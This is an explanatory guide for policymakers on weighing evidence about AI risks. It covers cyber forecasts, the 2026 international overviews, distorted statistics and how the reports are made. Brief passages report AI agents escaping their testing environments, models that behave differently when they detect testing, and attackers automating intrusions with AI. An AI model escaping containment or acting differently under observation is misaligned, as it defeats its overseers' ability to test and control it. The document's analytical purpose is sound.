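# Judging the evidence on AI risks: a reference for policymakers

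## What is a risk claim about AI, and why is it hard to judge?

A risk claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that AI causes, or could cause, a particular harm to particular people, with some likelihood and severity. Security agencies, companies, researchers, campaigners and journalists all make such claims, about harms ranging from fraud and faked images to unemployment and biological weapons. Ministers, legislators and officials must decide which claims warrant a law, funding or a public warning. Two international overviews of the evidence were published in 2026 to help them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February, and the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) appeared in July.

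Most of the claims now in dispute concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text, images and code, from which it learns patterns, rather than writing out rules for it. They then train it further to give useful answers, and add a chat window, web access and filters to turn it into a system such as ChatGPT. The difference between model and system affects risk because a filter that blocks requests for malicious code is part of the system, and does not apply when someone runs the model alone. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model, and after that nobody can recall it.

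The UN panel contrasts general-purpose AI with task-specific AI, such as the tools that have helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. Unlike a screening tool, a general-purpose system has no single job that a regulator can check it against.

The panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using tools. Those tools may include a web browser, a payment service or a company's files. An agent may act before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

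### The parts of a claim

A minister could do little with the claim "AI will enable cyberattacks", whether it came from an intelligence chief or a firm selling security software. To judge it, the minister would have to ask which system is meant, what harm it would do and to whom, how likely and how severe that harm is, by when, and compared with what.

Some official forecasts answer most of these questions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI-enabled tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so lead to more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

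| Part of the claim | "AI will enable cyberattacks" | The NCSC forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | "AI" | AI-enabled tools |
| Which harm | "cyberattacks" | More attacks through known flaws |
| To whom | Missing | Owners of systems without current security fixes |
| How likely | "will" | "almost certainly" |
| How severe | Missing | Volume of attacks only, not damage |
| By when | Missing | By 2027 |
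| Compared with what | Missing | Implied: the volume at the time of the forecast |

Even here, there is little evidence about severity. The number of attacks could double with little change in the damage if the extra attacks were crude and mostly failed.

The vague sentence becomes several claims of very different strength, depending on how one fills in the blanks. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI. They are uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. In the evidence up to December 2025, they knew of no reported attack that AI had carried out from start to finish on its own. The closest case was an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which the attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort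 and people stepped in only at critical decisions. A politician who hears that criminals use AI and repeats it as "AI is driving up cybercrime" has replaced a well-supported claim with an unsettled one, without any new evidence.

Speakers most easily leave out the "compared with what" part of a risk claim. One baseline is the ordinary level of the harm. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the UK was handling four nationally significant cyber incidents a week, a rate that had held relatively steady since the previous October. Anyone can compare a forecast of a sharp rise in such incidents with that figure.

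Another baseline is what people could already do without AI, using tools such as web search. The risk that AI adds beyond this baseline is called marginal risk. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described a wave of attacks by people using AI agents and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". What changed was the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. So the marginal risk looks small if the claim is about new kinds of attack, but considerable if it is about how many attacks one person can run.

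A report's summary can also leave out part of a claim made in the body. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software during a competition. In the chapter on cyberattacks, the 77% covers only vulnerabilities that the organisers had added to the software, though the agent also found some unintended ones. Someone who reads only the summary could conclude that AI finds three quarters of all the flaws in ordinary programs. The competition could not have measured that, because nobody knew how many other flaws the software contained.

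### Risk and uncertainty

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech, where the word covers anything that might go wrong. In the paper, one assesses risk by the likelihood of an event and the severity of its impacts, and uncertainty arises when one cannot reliably estimate one or both.

The practical difference shows up as soon as somebody tries to do the sum. In the simplest form of risk assessment,

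expected loss per year = probability of the event in a year × damage if it happens.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost £10 billion. If the probability of an attack is 1% a year, the expected loss is £100 million a year, and an official can compare the cost of defences with that figure. Now suppose that competent people put the probability anywhere between 0.01% and 10% a year. The expected loss is then between £1 million and £1 billion a year, which is too wide a range to set a budget. The official now faces uncertainty about the probability, even though everyone agrees on the damage.

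Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé give the example of cyberattacks, where we may know that advanced AI can assist with certain tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become. The size of a harm can be uncertain even when the harm is already occurring. Bengio and colleagues regard the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, but find that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

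### Three statements that people confuse

Someone who warns about AI may mean that a harm has happened, that a capability exists, or that future systems could lead to harm. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. The NCSC, for example, made all three kinds of claim within about a month in autumn 2026.

On 24 November, the agency said that a harm had happened. It had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, it said, and organisations in multiple sectors were reporting incidents. Reports from victims are the natural evidence for such a statement, and the questions to ask are how complete the reports are and how anyone established that AI played a part.

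On 1 December the agency wrote about an AI capability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no planted flaw for them to find. This evidence is a test result that shows what the models can do in a test environment, and nobody was attacked.

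Horne had made the statement about the future on 3 November, warning that cyber incidents in Britain could increase on an unprecedented scale within months, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. No observation can confirm such a statement on the day it is made, since it depends on trends and on reasoning about how attackers will behave.

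Martin's article of 3 November also reports that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The statement about a "marked rise" came three weeks later. The two may be compatible, since attackers could be using AI in a growing share of attacks without attacking more often overall. Or the agency may have received the autumn's incident reports in the meantime. The distinction would matter to anyone quoting either statement in a parliamentary debate.

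The most common mistake is to treat evidence that a model has a capability as evidence that it will cause harm. Harm also requires a person with a motive, access to the model, a vulnerable target and conditions that resemble the test. Bengio and colleagues note that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot see it. They also describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. In biology, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A novice who wanted to make a weapon would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier these requirements still are.

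The absence of harm so far also does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model may have that capability for months before anybody uses it to cause harm.

Claims about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, need particular care. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. In December, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé opened their article with recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments. These escapes are relevant evidence, but they don't settle whether there will be a system that nobody can bring back under control, which is still a claim about the future.

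### Why the evidence lags

AI systems change faster than researchers can publish. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study takes a year from its first test to publication, the newest systems by then can handle tasks about three to eight times as long as the systems it tested could. On CyberGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) in which an agent must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

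Studies of biological risk have become outdated in the same way. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than a comparison group does without it. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, that some had small samples, and that they went out of date quickly as models improved. A more recent study found that AI without its usual safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. An official who had read only the earlier studies might have been wrong about the systems on sale, even though the findings were right for the systems tested.

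Developers hold much of the remaining evidence. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong in training and how the model did in internal tests, and they can see how customers use it. They also run internal systems that are more capable than those available to the public. The UN panel observes that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but it prevents outsiders from confirming or refuting many claims. Few can afford to repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloadable models pose a different problem, because people can run them on their own machines, where even the developer can't see how they are used.

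Some risk claims are also hard to judge because they concern events that have never happened, such as an AI-designed pandemic or an AI system permanently escaping human control. Fire insurers can use long records of past fires, but no such records exist for these events, so researchers rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theoretical analysis. Law and ethics restrict the experiments too. A team that wants to know whether AI helps people make a pathogen cannot ask volunteers to make one, so it has them culture harmless bacteria and uses the results to infer whether AI would help with a pathogen.

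An AI system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or harmful the system will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

### The evidence dilemma

Both overviews call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", and that those who wait for conclusive data may "leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". The UN panel writes that policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but that the time to make them may have passed "by the time the evidence exists".

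These two versions of the dilemma differ slightly. Bengio and colleagues say that acting early risks bad policy, and that waiting for conclusive evidence risks harm that could have been prevented. The panel's sentence mentions only the risk of waiting, so a reader who saw it first could take it for an argument in favour of acting soon. The fuller version is the more useful definition, though it does not settle which risk should weigh more, which is disputed.

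### Who has to decide, and what

Most of the people who face this dilemma are not specialists. In its press release for the panel's report, the United Nations (2026) described governments as "making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty". Some of those decisions concern the technology itself, such as whether to require independent tests before a model's release, whether to make companies report serious incidents, and who should be liable when an agent causes a loss. Others concern its use, such as whether a health service may let staff consult a general-purpose chatbot, or what age checks a companion app must have. A finance ministry that pays to replace old hospital computers is also acting on a claim about AI-assisted attacks, even if its budget never mentions AI.

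Different decisions depend on different parts of a claim. The official with the hospital computers needs to know who is exposed and by when, but does not need a precise probability, because unpatched machines are a liability under almost any forecast. A legislator drafting a duty to test new models needs to know which systems are dangerous and how much they add to what people can already do. If they add very little, the duty imposes costs without any benefit.

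According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their officials have to rely on other people's summaries of the evidence, and often on the claims of parties with an interest in the outcome.

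## Where do exaggerated and dismissive claims about AI risk come from?

Nearly everyone who makes a claim about AI risk has something to gain from it. An AI developer wants investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are safe. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they warn about. Campaign groups attract money and attention with alarming claims, and companies that oppose new rules benefit when legislators think the danger is hype. Universities want press coverage for their research, and editors want headlines that people click on.

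Most of these people probably believe what they say, and a claim can be true even when the speaker has a motive for making it. A burglar alarm salesman, for example, can be right about burglary in the area. But the motive does affect how much an official learns from hearing the claim.

### When a developer's warning counts as evidence

Lawyers give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom say such things unless they are true. A developer's warning about its own AI is harder to judge, because it can both harm and help the company. Saying "our next model could be dangerous" may put off customers and invite regulation. It also signals to investors that the company has built something extraordinary, and it may help to bring in rules that a large company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals cannot.

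One way to judge a company's warning about its own AI model is to ask how likely the company would be to give it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention. Hearing the warning should then raise the official's estimate only to about 14%. Suppose instead that the company cancels a profitable release, which it would do half the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were not. The estimate should then rise from 10% to about 53%.

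The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. A developer would call its product safe in either case, so the bare statement should hardly move anyone.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed certain risk thresholds. Restricting a model means giving up sales, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a speech. But the companies set these thresholds themselves, without a standard evaluation or any outside check. An outsider cannot tell whether a company held a model back because it was dangerous, because it was expensive to run, or because scarcity attracts publicity. A warning is much more credible when the developer also shares the test results behind it.

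### From a UN report to a page title

A claim can also change a good deal as people repeat it, even when nobody involved has a product to sell. The coverage of the UN panel's report on 1 July 2026 is a good example because readers can trace the wording from the report to the title of a news page.

The panel wrote in its executive summary that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions.

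The United Nations press release quoted Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "as capabilities continue to increase", either on its own or because of malicious users. In the summary, which forty people had negotiated, the missing guarantee concerned agents and their instructions. Bengio's statement was his alone, and it concerned catastrophe. It sounds more alarming than it is, because someone could agree with it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or one in three.

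Reuters then wrote a story, which The Jerusalem Post published online under the title *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. In the story's opening sentence, the panel warns that there are "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". The sentence omits Bengio's name and his condition that capabilities continue to increase, so a statement about future AI reads like one about current AI. Reuters quoted Bengio's full sentence a few lines further down, where readers could find both.

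The same Reuters story also distorted another of the panel's findings. The panel's doubling time of four to seven months came from one study and applied only to the length of certain software tasks. Reuters reported that AI's "task complexity" doubles at that rate and mentioned neither limit, so readers could not correct the error themselves.

The story's headline, that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, was accurate. But a web page has a second title in its code, which browsers show on the tab and search engines often show in their results. In this page's second title, the panel warned of "catastrophic harm to science", a claim that did not appear in the story. Bengio had mentioned science only to say that it could not give a guarantee, but the title described harm to science instead of harm to people. It is unclear how the mistake arose, though it looks as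 if a person or a program condensed Bengio's words into one line.

The code also contained separate titles for link previews on social networks. The title for Twitter, now X, was the accurate headline, but the general title, which Facebook uses, was the mistaken one. Two people sharing the same article could therefore have sent their friends different claims.

| Step | Wording | What was lost or changed |
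|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | A gap in risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | – |
| Bengio's statement | Science "currently cannot guarantee" there will be no catastrophic harm | The agreed text of forty people; the narrower sense of "guarantee" |
| Reuters, opening sentence | "no guarantees" | Bengio's name; the condition about growing capabilities |
| Page title | "catastrophic harm to science" | The people at risk; any link to what Bengio had said |

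Other outlets did better. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's sentence in full and attributed it to him. The headlines *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) and *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* (The Standard) were calm and consistent with the report.

Some of the pressure towards a louder message was visible at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, a reporter from the AFP news agency asked whether the panel shouldn't be able to say that a certain direction could mean the end of humanity. Bengio declined, and argued that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences. He had already said that people want to hear one story about the future, when there are several plausible ones, including one in which AI stops improving. Maria Ressa, the Filipino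 journalist who co-chairs the panel with him, said that careful, hedged warnings are quiet, and that quiet "loses to loud".

However, some of the amplification came from the UN's own publicity, before any journalist had written about the report. The panel's mandate rules out policy advice, but Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the report by telling governments "do not wait". In the press release, Ressa spoke of risks "to our species", a phrase that does not appear in the executive summary.

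### "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks"

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) counted 2,811 such attacks in 2023 and 2024, and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to criminal groups that it said used AI. The paper's executive summary turned this into "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

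A group can use AI without AI driving its attacks. If a gang asks a chatbot to correct the English in its ransom notes, a method that counts by group will classify all of the gang's attacks as AI-driven.

The paper's 2,272 attacks equal the combined totals for eight groups in one of its tables, so the 81% figure depends on eight yes-or-no judgements about whether a group used AI. LockBit had the most attacks, 815. If Siegel and colleagues had decided that LockBit did not use AI, the figure would have dropped to 52%.

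These judgements were based on little evidence. For four of the eight groups, with 1,707 attacks between them, the source in the table is an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the CISA advisories mention AI, and that the paper doesn't define "AI-enabled". For a fifth group, Akira, the source is an article forecasting AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is after the period the paper covers.

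The trade press repeated the stronger wording. In September, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Security researchers read the paper in late October, and Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). By 31 October, MIT's business school had taken the paper down, with a note that it was being updated. Siegel replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", which is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places.

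Two of the paper's four named authors worked at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk, and the paper ends by urging organisations to embrace AI to manage that risk. Companies also pay to belong to the MIT programme that published the paper. Gooding, who makes these points, writes for another security vendor, but readers can check these claims against the paper.

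The claim had some basis, since at least one of the eight groups, BlackBasta, did use AI. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes leaked messages in which BlackBasta members discuss using ChatGPT for phishing emails, debugging and checking stolen email addresses. But the commentary finds little evidence that AI has changed how such criminals operate, and help with these tasks is far from enough to show that AI drives the attacks.

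People can also spread an exaggerated impression without using a false number. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which 38% of the security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured what they feared, and some may have picked up that fear from headlines about the 80%. Others could then pick it up from a new headline about the chiefs' fear.

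### "95% of AI pilots fail"

Another figure with MIT's name on it misled people in the opposite direction that year. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They belonged to or worked with NANDA, a project that came out of the MIT Media Lab and builds infrastructure for AI agents.

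The figures come from asking organisations how far they had got with general-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT, and with task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a single job such as analysing contracts.

| | Looked into it | Ran a pilot | Put it to successful use | Success among those that ran a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

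The 95% figure includes every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row. Most of these had never piloted a task-specific tool (80% of all the organisations had not), so they had no pilot that could fail. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, one in four succeeded. Among those that piloted general-purpose tools, about four in five succeeded.

A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Tools that broke even or helped a little did not count, so the results don't show "zero return" either. Wiblin hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk among other problems. He argues that the standard for success is high for any new technology to meet within six months.

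Wiblin also notes that the 5% represents very few companies. It seems to come from interviews with 52 organisations, so it would be two or three companies. If it was three, the usual margin of error would run from about 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues themselves called the figures "directionally accurate".

The MIT NANDA report's inconsistent wording also encouraged the misreading. It describes the 5% as a share of organisations in one place and of "integrated AI pilots" in another, and elsewhere gives a 95% failure rate for "enterprise AI solutions". Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% came from. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Werbach and adds that the report was hard to obtain because readers had to fill in a form first. Raynovich's firm sells research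 on successful AI projects, so it had an interest in disputing the report, and Raynovich admits that the firm's data are also biased.

Many people therefore learned of the figure from the business magazine Fortune, where Estrada (2025) wrote on 18 August that about 5% of AI pilot programmes "achieve rapid revenue acceleration". The report's figure was the share of organisations that saw an effect on productivity or profit, but Estrada presented it as the share of pilots with fast-growing revenue. Estrada also gave the number of interviews as 150, but the number in the report is 52.

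Shares in several large technology companies fell within days of the MIT report. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, links the fall partly to the report and partly to remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI start-ups. Kahn thinks investors were looking for reasons to sell. Kahn also notes that the report blamed the way companies used the tools more than the models.

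But even Kahn's article, written to correct a misreading, contains one. Kahn writes that S&P Global found that companies had abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots. S&P Global (2025) actually reported that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17%, and that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its trial projects. Kahn confused companies with projects, the same mistake that had turned a 25% success rate into 5%, but it did little harm here because 42% and 46% are close.

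As with the ransomware paper, the conclusion suited the people who wrote it. Challapally and colleagues found that AI tools fail because they do not learn or remember, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would help. Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the results, but Wiblin called their reading of the data strained at best.

People who think AI is overhyped often cite the figure, and they can easily go on to conclude that the dangers are overhyped too. That would not follow even if the 95% were right, because whether an insurance company can make money from a contract-reading tool has little to do with whether a fraudster can clone a voice. Challapally and colleagues also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, which suggests that the technology has some use. They did their research in the first half of 2025, so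 anyone who quotes the figure in December 2026 is describing systems that developers have since replaced several times.

Much of both documents' reach came from their association with MIT. Neither had been peer reviewed, but journalists called each an MIT study, and Wiblin admits doing the same. Officials short of time will find it more useful to ask what the researchers counted, and what they divided it by, than where they worked.

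### Understatement without a motive

Some claims understate a risk even though nobody gains from it. At the UN launch, a Reuters reporter asked why the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank seemed unworried about the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Bengio answered that economists wait for strong evidence, and that their studies of AI and jobs lag behind the technology. Ressa did not think economists were silent, and attributed their caution to honest uncertainty, since forecasts of AI's effects differ by a factor of ten.

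Both explanations may be right, and in either case the error arises when someone shortens the result. "We have not yet found an effect" is a statement about the evidence, but people can change it to "there is no effect" as easily as they change "cannot guarantee" to "could cause".

Ressa also called the panel's report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty scientists who have to agree do not settle on the most alarming claim. That is plausible, but the need to agree will also have ruled out the most reassuring claim.

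An easy way to mislead is to quote one true finding and leave out another. The UN panel cites two studies' worth of data in the same paragraph. In the American data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while the Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A campaigner could quote only the American finding, and a lobbyist only the Danish one. The panel takes the contrast to mean that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions.

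## How are the official overviews of AI risk produced, and how far can they be trusted?

Officials cannot check every claim about AI and have reason to discount many of the people making them, so they need somebody to read the research and set out what it supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* were written to do this. Both are better starting points than a press release, because readers can trace their claims to sources and neither is meant to sell anything. But they were written to deadlines, within mandates set by governments, and often from evidence that only AI companies could supply.

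### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began in November 2023, when governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the science. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The British government publishes the series, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal where Bengio works.

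Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text. A team of more than 30 writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to advisers nominated by governments, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Eighteen companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, alongside about thirty civil society organisations. The writers adopted the comments they considered appropriate. The "over 100 experts" usually cited in descriptions of the report include both writers and advisers, so the figure does not mean that a hundred people approved each sentence.

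The published list of nominating bodies behind the phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" names 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The list includes China but not the United States, although many Americans contributed as individuals. The absence is significant because, by the UN panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined.

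The government nominees gave technical feedback but had no veto. Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, though according to a disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views. The two statements are compatible because he is responsible for a summary of other people's research, some of which he may think is wrong.

Each section on a risk or a remedy includes a passage on "evidence gaps". In the section on helping societies absorb harm from AI, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that many measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. A finance ministry should probably read that passage before paying for such a measure.

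### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, without a vote, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It then appointed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates to serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

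The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had three months to produce its report. The members met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Their account of the process mentions no outside review of the draft and describes wider consultation with other experts as a later step. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, helped pay for the work.

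No member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous". There are other signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding covers only the United States. The difference is small, but a minister who quotes the summary will get the year wrong and apply an American figure to the world.

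The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so the report does not cover autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

Near the end of its report, the panel lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy, how much AI raises the danger of a deliberately created pandemic, and whether the many existing AI rules and codes are effective. Anyone citing the report should first check whether their subject is on the list. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

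### What governments do to a climate report

People often compare both overviews with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments play a far larger part in IPCC reports than in either overview. Experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments review a third, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

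Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a comprehensive and balanced account without discussing every line, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). After that, a chapter's text can change only for small editorial corrections or to make it consistent with the approved summary, and the IPCC has to identify changes made for consistency in writing.

Governments put effort into approving the summary because officials and journalists read it far more than the chapters. Its sentences end up in ministers' speeches and news coverage, and the approval session is the last chance to shape them, as *The Politics of Approval* points out. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, regard government endorsement as a key reason people see the IPCC as a success. Approval makes the member states active participants, and a government that has agreed to a sentence about rising seas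 will find it awkward to dispute it at the next climate summit.

The drawback is that governments bargain over the scientific text. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on one climate summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. The research institute IISD, whose reporters had observed the session, stressed that no single delegation had dominated. Both accounts can be true, since several delegations can each soften a different sentence. The session ran 49 hours past its scheduled end, which led to complaints that it was not inclusive, presumably because some small delegations could not stay.

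*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop of specialists, warns that an IPCC for AI would face similar pressure. Leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks of their systems as low, and a government that hosts those developers could argue for milder wording on their behalf.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
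| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Who settles the summary's wording | The writers and their chair | The 40 members | Government delegates |
| Time between main reports | About a year | About a year, with short briefs in between | About six years |
| Main gain | No government can strike out a finding | Members from every region, and a UN mandate | Governments have agreed to the text |
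| Main loss | Governments can ignore or disown it | The same, and little outside review so far | Slow, and open to political pressure |

The strongest argument against copying the IPCC may be that it is slow. It has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a large AI research conference organise something similar. At the pace cited by the UN's AI panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete would double ten to eighteen times in the six years between reports.

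A middle course would let governments comment on the drafts in public but not approve them. Readers could then see which findings a government objected to, and the writers would still decide what the report says. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A body that gets the balance wrong, he argues, loses its authority. Neither AI overview has yet had to defend, at least in public, a finding that a powerful government wanted removed, so it is too early to say whether they have the balance right.

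### How the overviews signal strong and weak evidence

IPCC scientists attach terms from fixed scales to many of their findings, so that a word such as "likely" always stands for the same range of probability. Neither AI overview introduces such a scale. When Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", they could mean a 60% or a 95% chance.

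The official overviews also signal the strength of evidence by describing some of it as "robust" and some as "early", and by noting when a finding comes from an experiment instead of ordinary use. They separate what has happened from what might happen. For the period up to 2030, they present four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, without choosing one as the forecast.

The UN panel relies more on small phrases, such as "one study finding" or "may have reduced". These are easy to miss, and the panel does not always use them consistently. In its summary, it writes that flattering chatbots have "been linked to" severe mental health incidents, including "documented deaths", but in the chapter on the subject, it writes that "court cases allege" that chatbots' failures led to deaths. The deaths are documented, but the courts had not yet decided whether the chatbots caused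 them.

### Evidence from the companies

Both overviews depend heavily on preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and on documents that AI companies publish about their own models. The Safety Report has more than 1,400 references. Only about a quarter of the first 80 are to journals, conference proceedings or scholarly books, but those 80 mostly concern how AI models work, and the proportion may differ in the chapters on risk.

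Preprints are hard to avoid in a field that moves this fast. Peer review can take longer than a model stays on sale, so a panel that accepted only journal articles would mostly describe models no longer in use. Company documents are often the only source on unreleased models. Readers need a way to tell which claims depend on these sources.

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on "industry-affiliated references", which are papers published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half their authors at such companies. If every reference for a claim about a product's safety has an asterisk, the claim is much closer to a company's account of itself than to an independent finding.

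But a missing asterisk proves little. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked at Google. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions has none either. Both seem to meet the definition, so the marking is incomplete. Even a complete set of asterisks would cover only authorship, not whether a university team had used a company's money or data.

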